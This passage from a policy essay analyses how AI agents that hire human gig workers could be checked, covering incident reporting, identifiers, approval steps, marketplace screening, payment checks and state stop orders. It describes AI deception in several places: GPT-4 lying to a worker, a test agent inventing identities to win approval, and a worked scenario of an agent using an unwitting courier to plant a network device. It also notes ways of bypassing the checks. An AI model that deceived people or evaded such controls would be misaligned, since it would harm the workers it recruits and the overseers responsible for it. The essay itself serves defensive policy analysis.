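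After release, developers can report what goes wrong. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, generally allows 72 hours. Under both laws, reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

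An agent that deceived a courier would not meet that part of the definition, because the courier is not the developer. Legislators could easily close the gap by requiring reports when a model recruits or deceives outsiders without authorisation. Reporting alone would still achieve little. Perez notes that neither law specifies what the officials who receive a report should do with it or gives them the power to interrupt the model.

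### The AI agent

An agent identifier is a code or cryptographic key that an agent presents when it opens an account or sends a request, so that others can tell which agent they are dealing with. It makes compartmentalisation harder, though it doesn't prevent the agent from hiring people. If one agent hired a photographer, a van driver and a courier under three different names, a shared identifier would let an investigator link the three jobs, much as Mehta and Deshkumar traced three display names on RentAHuman to one account.

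The identifier must also lead to a responsible person. In August 2026 an American appeals court took the view that a person, not the agent, does the "accessing" under federal hacking law. Masnick (2026) writes on Techdirt that the hard part is working out which person. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) favours decentralised identifiers, which software can generate without a central provider. Each one is unique, but an agent could generate a new one for every courier unless something ties the identifier to a person.

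According to *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), the leading companies that sell identity software register each agent, bind it to a verified person or organisation, and keep a continuous record of its actions. But *AI Identity* (2026) points out that no technical standard covers the whole process of delegation and that the United States has no federal law on AI identity. A user's agent may instruct other agents before one of them hires a tasker, and the link to the user could disappear at any of these steps. It is too early to tell whether identity schemes will work at scale, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

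Users or their banks can also limit what an agent spends. A limit enforced by the bank works even if the agent is dishonest. But an agent with a $500 limit could still buy 20 errands at $25 each, the median price on RentAHuman in February 2026. Limiting the number of people an agent may hire would address the danger more directly. Neither limit would stop an agent from persuading or threatening people into working for nothing.

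Human approval before an agent hires or contacts a stranger could protect every kind of helper. Mehta and Deshkumar propose it for jobs that exceed a set price or number of workers, or that involve certain types of task. A price limit would have to be very low to catch many jobs, because 37.5% of the postings they studied paid less than $10.

Approval also takes time. If a company ran 2,000 agents that each hired five people a day, and each request took three minutes to review, the reviews would take 500 hours a day, or more than 60 full-time staff. The company would be tempted to cut each review to a few seconds, much as the benefits office in the earlier example did. A request to photograph a loading bay looks harmless on its own, so the person approving it should see the agent's overall goal and everyone it has already hired.

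Software outside the agent has to enforce the approval step. Mehta and Deshkumar suggest building it into the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to marketplaces, but an agent able to open the same marketplace in a browser could bypass the step.

### The marketplace and the payment service

A marketplace can check who its clients are, screen their postings, and tell workers whether the client is an AI. RentAHuman seems to have done little of this in February 2026. Advertisements asking workers to create 100 accounts with shared passwords ran without being removed, and several problematic postings carried the site's "certified" badge.

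Seven simple screening rules did well on the postings that Mehta and Deshkumar had collected, but human moderators could have read every posting. After its first week, the site received roughly 10 to 15 a day, which one person could have read in about an hour at five minutes each. A larger marketplace could use software for most postings and have people read those that send a worker to a particular address. There were very few of these in February (the paper counts 14 but also gives the share as 8.3%, which would be 25). Moderators would still miss a plan whose jobs looked innocent one at a time, especially if the agent spread them across several sites.

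Labelling AI clients would cost almost nothing. Mehta and Deshkumar want workers to see accurate information about the client and the channel through which each posting arrived. An unwitting courier wouldn't learn from a label what is in a parcel, but it might prompt him to ask for a human contact before he accepts. A related rule in the EU's AI Act is due to apply from August 2026. It requires companies to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. The rule applies more clearly to GPT-4's messages to the TaskRabbit worker than to a written advertisement.

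A label that reads either "human" or "AI" is hard to apply when both have done part of the work. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) examines how freelancers disclose their use of AI. Its interviews and surveys found that workers' habits, clients' expectations and written policies often did not match, and it argues against all-or-nothing rules. Clients would have the same problem. A client might ask a chatbot to improve an advertisement he had written, or approve 50 AI-written ones without reading them. It would be more useful to tell workers whether a named person has read the job and takes responsibility for it.

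Payment services can notice that one client is paying several people who don't know each other. Banks in most countries already have to verify their customers' identities and report suspicious payments. But an agent that uses its owner's card will pass the identity check, because the card belongs to a real customer, and a $25 payment rarely looks suspicious. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* describes RentAHuman paying workers in stablecoins (cryptocurrencies tied to an ordinary currency). A bank may not see these payments until the worker converts the stablecoins.

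Perez proposes a delay before certain actions become final, for instance by holding a transfer before it settles or a message before it is sent. For an AI agent that hires people, holding the message would be more useful, because workers are usually paid after the job. Delaying a payment might prevent the next job but not the one just finished.

### The helper and the workplace

An employee can confirm an instruction through a second channel that the sender did not supply. For example, a bank clerk who receives an urgent payment order by email can ring her manager on the number in the staff directory. This takes a few minutes and protects subordinate and deceived helpers. A call that the sender arranges does not protect them. In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call in which fraudsters used AI to imitate his colleagues, including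 the chief financial officer.

Two-person approval works best when both people look at the evidence for themselves. If an AI has a 20% chance of deceiving any one employee, it has a 4% chance of deceiving two who check independently. If both rely on the same AI-written summary, the chance could be close to 20%. The organisation also has to know that both approvers are real people, since the agent in AISI's July 2026 test invented several identities to press for approval of its code. Armies could require a second officer to check an AI's plan against outside information, but Directive 3000.09 does not cover software that only plans.

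Helpers who become suspicious need a safe way to report their concerns. California and Connecticut forbid the developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against safety staff who tell a superior, the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

These protections give a worried engineer a safer option than copying a model's weights to an outside laboratory. They don't cover gig workers or staff at companies that merely use AI. Someone whom an AI is coercing into helping it needs something else, such as immunity for small offences, because the AI may be threatening to expose what they have already done for it.

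### The state

The AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI practices since February 2025. Under Article 5, companies may not sell or use a system that impairs people's ability to make an informed decision through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if this leads them to do something they would not otherwise have done and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm to them or someone else. The ban applies whether or not the impairment is intended. It could therefore cover a system that lies to a courier about a dangerous parcel. It probably wouldn't cover GPT-4's lie about its eyesight, because solving a CAPTCHA is unlikely to count as significant harm.

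A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation, and might apply to one that singled out heavily indebted workers for dangerous jobs. But an ordinary advertisement that offers a fair price and doesn't mention the job's purpose would probably be legal under both bans. The Act also excludes AI used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, so it wouldn't protect soldiers from a manipulative AI commander.

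Other parts of the Act could matter more for hiring, but they are not yet in force. The Act classes AI systems intended for recruiting workers as high-risk and requires them to have human oversight and a way to stop them safely. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even then, the duties might not cover a general-purpose agent that hired a courier on its own initiative, because nobody had intended it for recruitment.

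Governments have also issued voluntary guidance. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, recommends limiting an agent's tools and permissions in advance and requiring human approval at important points. China's ethics and safety guidelines of May 2026 advise service providers to set up emergency intervention mechanisms, according to Perez. Such advice is easy to adopt, but it lets companies decide which actions are important enough to need approval, and they could easily exclude a £20 errand.

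In the United States, thirteen laws in twelve states require companion chatbots to tell users they are talking to a machine and to refer those who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. None requires a company to end a conversation. A California bill that did not pass would have stopped a chatbot from replying after a user's second credible expression of crisis within 72 hours, until a human moderator had read the exchange. Such a pause might have interrupted Jaswant Singh Chail's conversations about dying, but a calm user planning an attack with a chatbot's encouragement would not trigger it.

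The most ambitious proposal would let the state stop an agent that is already running. Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contained binding requirements to stop anything. In June 2026, the American government used an export-control order against foreign users to restrict two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

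Perez wants an oversight agency to be able to act without first going to court. Courts are usually too slow for a fast-moving harm and depend on a claimant coming forward. Under his proposal, the agency could order cloud companies, hosts of AI models and the gateways that carry agents' requests to interrupt a specified activity when necessary to avert serious, imminent harm. Each order would state its reasons, expire after a short period unless the agency renewed it, and set conditions for restarting. Affected companies could obtain a prompt review.

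The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026 but not enacted, has a similar review process. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and would get an answer within five days, with the order staying in force in the meantime. But the bill would apply only after an incident, and it would not cover cloud companies that only supply the computers.

The legal power to order an AI system stopped is not enough if nobody can carry out the order. Perez used two language models to classify 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm and found that nothing had stopped the system in about 80% of them. In 35 incidents involving AI agents, a stop was possible in principle but somebody lacked the means to carry it out. In 30 of these, the missing means were technical rather than legal. These figures are rough, because when Perez checked 24 cases on which the models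 had agreed, he overruled them in five. The figures still support his demand that companies prepare for emergencies by building and maintaining ways to stop their agents.

Shutting down an agent also doesn't stop the people it has hired. Perez notes that a shutdown can't recall messages already sent or payments already made, and a courier already carrying a parcel will keep going. A stop order should therefore require the marketplace to contact everyone working for that agent. The marketplace would need a list of these workers that the agent couldn't delete, and a way to prove that the warning was genuine.

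### A suspicious delivery

Suppose an AI agent advertises a $60 job that involves collecting a registered package from the post office, using your own ID, and handing it to a technician at the back entrance of an office building by 17:00. Nothing about the job is unusual. The Decoder found a request to collect a registered package, and Financial Express' *Beyond the bot* mentions setting up hardware in offices and making collections that require ID. RentAHuman suggests collecting a package as a sample task.

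In this case, the package contains a small computer that would give the agent access to the company's network. The technician has received an email, apparently from head office, telling him to plug it in. The courier is an unwitting instrument, while the technician thinks he is obeying his employer. The agent may have gone beyond its user's wishes, or the user may want the break-in.

| Check | If the user knows nothing | If the user wants the break-in |
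|---|---|---|
| Developer's tests and safety training | Work if they produce a model that refuses to deceive the technician | The same, unless the user removes the safeguards |
| Agent identifier | Doesn't stop the job, but helps police find the user | Helps only if the user's identity is genuine |
| Spending limit | Probably misses a $60 job | Misses it |
| Approval before hiring | Works if the user asks what is in the package | Fails, because the user approves |
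| Identity check on the client | Fails, because the account is genuine | May deter the user, unless he borrows an identity |
| Job screening | Probably misses it | Probably misses it |
| AI-client label | May lead the courier to ask questions | The same, unless the user posts the job himself |
| Payment checks | Miss one payment, but may connect several | The same |
| Technician calls head office | Works | Works |
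| Second employee checks the request | Works if he or she looks beyond the email | The same |
| State stop order | Too late unless somebody has already reported the plan | The same |

Requiring the user's approval before hiring protects well against an agent that acts without the user's knowledge, but it is useless against a user who wants the crime. The technician's phone call works in both cases because it doesn't depend on the honesty of the agent or the user. Unlike a marketplace moderator, he also knows who his employer is and whether anybody had ordered new equipment.

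Suppose, for illustration, that approval has a 50% chance of stopping the plan, the AI-client label has a 10% chance, and the technician has a 70% chance of calling head office. If these chances are independent, the plan gets past all three 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 13.5% of the time. If the user is part of the plan, approval provides no check and the figure rises to 27%. A convincing cover story could raise either figure by reassuring both the courier and the technician.

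If the technician refuses the package but does not report it, the agent can try another office. If he reports it, the marketplace can use the agent's identifier to find its other jobs, and police can examine the device and trace the user. The checks are therefore much more useful when the organisations running them share what they find.

### Open models and foreign platforms

Some companies publish the weights of their models for anyone to download and run. A developer can test such a model before publishing it but cannot withdraw every copy afterwards. A user can also retrain a copy to remove its safeguards and run it without an identifier. A stop order could still reach a cloud company that rented out the hardware, but it would not stop a copy running on a private machine that the authorities didn't know about.

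A marketplace could likewise move to a country that doesn't enforce the rules. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research on anonymous online markets, which reliably reappeared after governments shut them down. Courts disagree about how far their orders can extend. Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order for Google to remove search results worldwide, but the EU's highest court declined to require worldwide removal in a privacy case.

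Voluntary cooperation can fill some of the gap. After the Conficker worm began spreading in November 2008, antivirus firms, domain registries and service providers worked together to contain it. But a participant later said that the group could not force members to do anything, because they would quit. Shutting down a marketplace would be harder, since it might be a legal business in its own country.

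Checks close to the physical act are the most reliable against open models and foreign platforms, because the courier and the technician are still in the same city wherever the software runs, and the post office can still ask for ID. But these checks protect only the places somebody thought to guard, so they would miss most of the preparation for an attack, such as photographing streets or renting an ordinary room.

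### Privacy and honest gig work

Identifying every client would expose many people with good reasons for privacy. A woman hiding from a violent husband might use an agent to have her belongings collected, and a data leak could reveal her new address. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* describes a Chinese national identity system that tries to avoid this. Businesses can check that an agent has an accountable owner without learning the owner's identity, which only a lawful authority can obtain.

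This protects people from companies and criminals but not from a state that abuses its authority. A leader planning a coup could also abuse the power to order stops, using it to disable the AI systems of officials or newspapers that opposed him. Requiring court approval for each disclosure and a public record of every stop order would reduce these risks, but only while the leader obeyed the courts.

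So far, gig workers have had to identify themselves more often than their clients. Workers' profiles on RentAHuman can carry identity-verification badges, and many jobs ask for personal details, but the client's label is unreliable. Financial Express found no mention of insurance or worker protection on the site. Requiring clients to identify themselves would be fairer than asking workers for more documents, and would give workers someone to pursue if they were injured on a job or the client refused to pay.

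Screening would also block honest work. Suppose a marketplace receives 10,000 postings a week, of which ten belong to a dangerous plan, and its filter catches 90% of the dangerous ones while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. Each week, the filter would flag nine dangerous postings and about 200 harmless ones. If the marketplace deleted them all, honest clients would lose their postings and workers would lose the income. If a person spent ten minutes reviewing each one instead, the reviews would take about 35 hours a week, roughly one full-time job.

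A marketplace could reduce the burden by reserving the strictest checks for jobs that involve entering restricted buildings, delivering unidentified packages, or using somebody else's accounts. Most photographers, shoppers and dog walkers could then work as before. The agent in the delivery case would face a strict check, but it could still hire photographers to study the building first without facing one.
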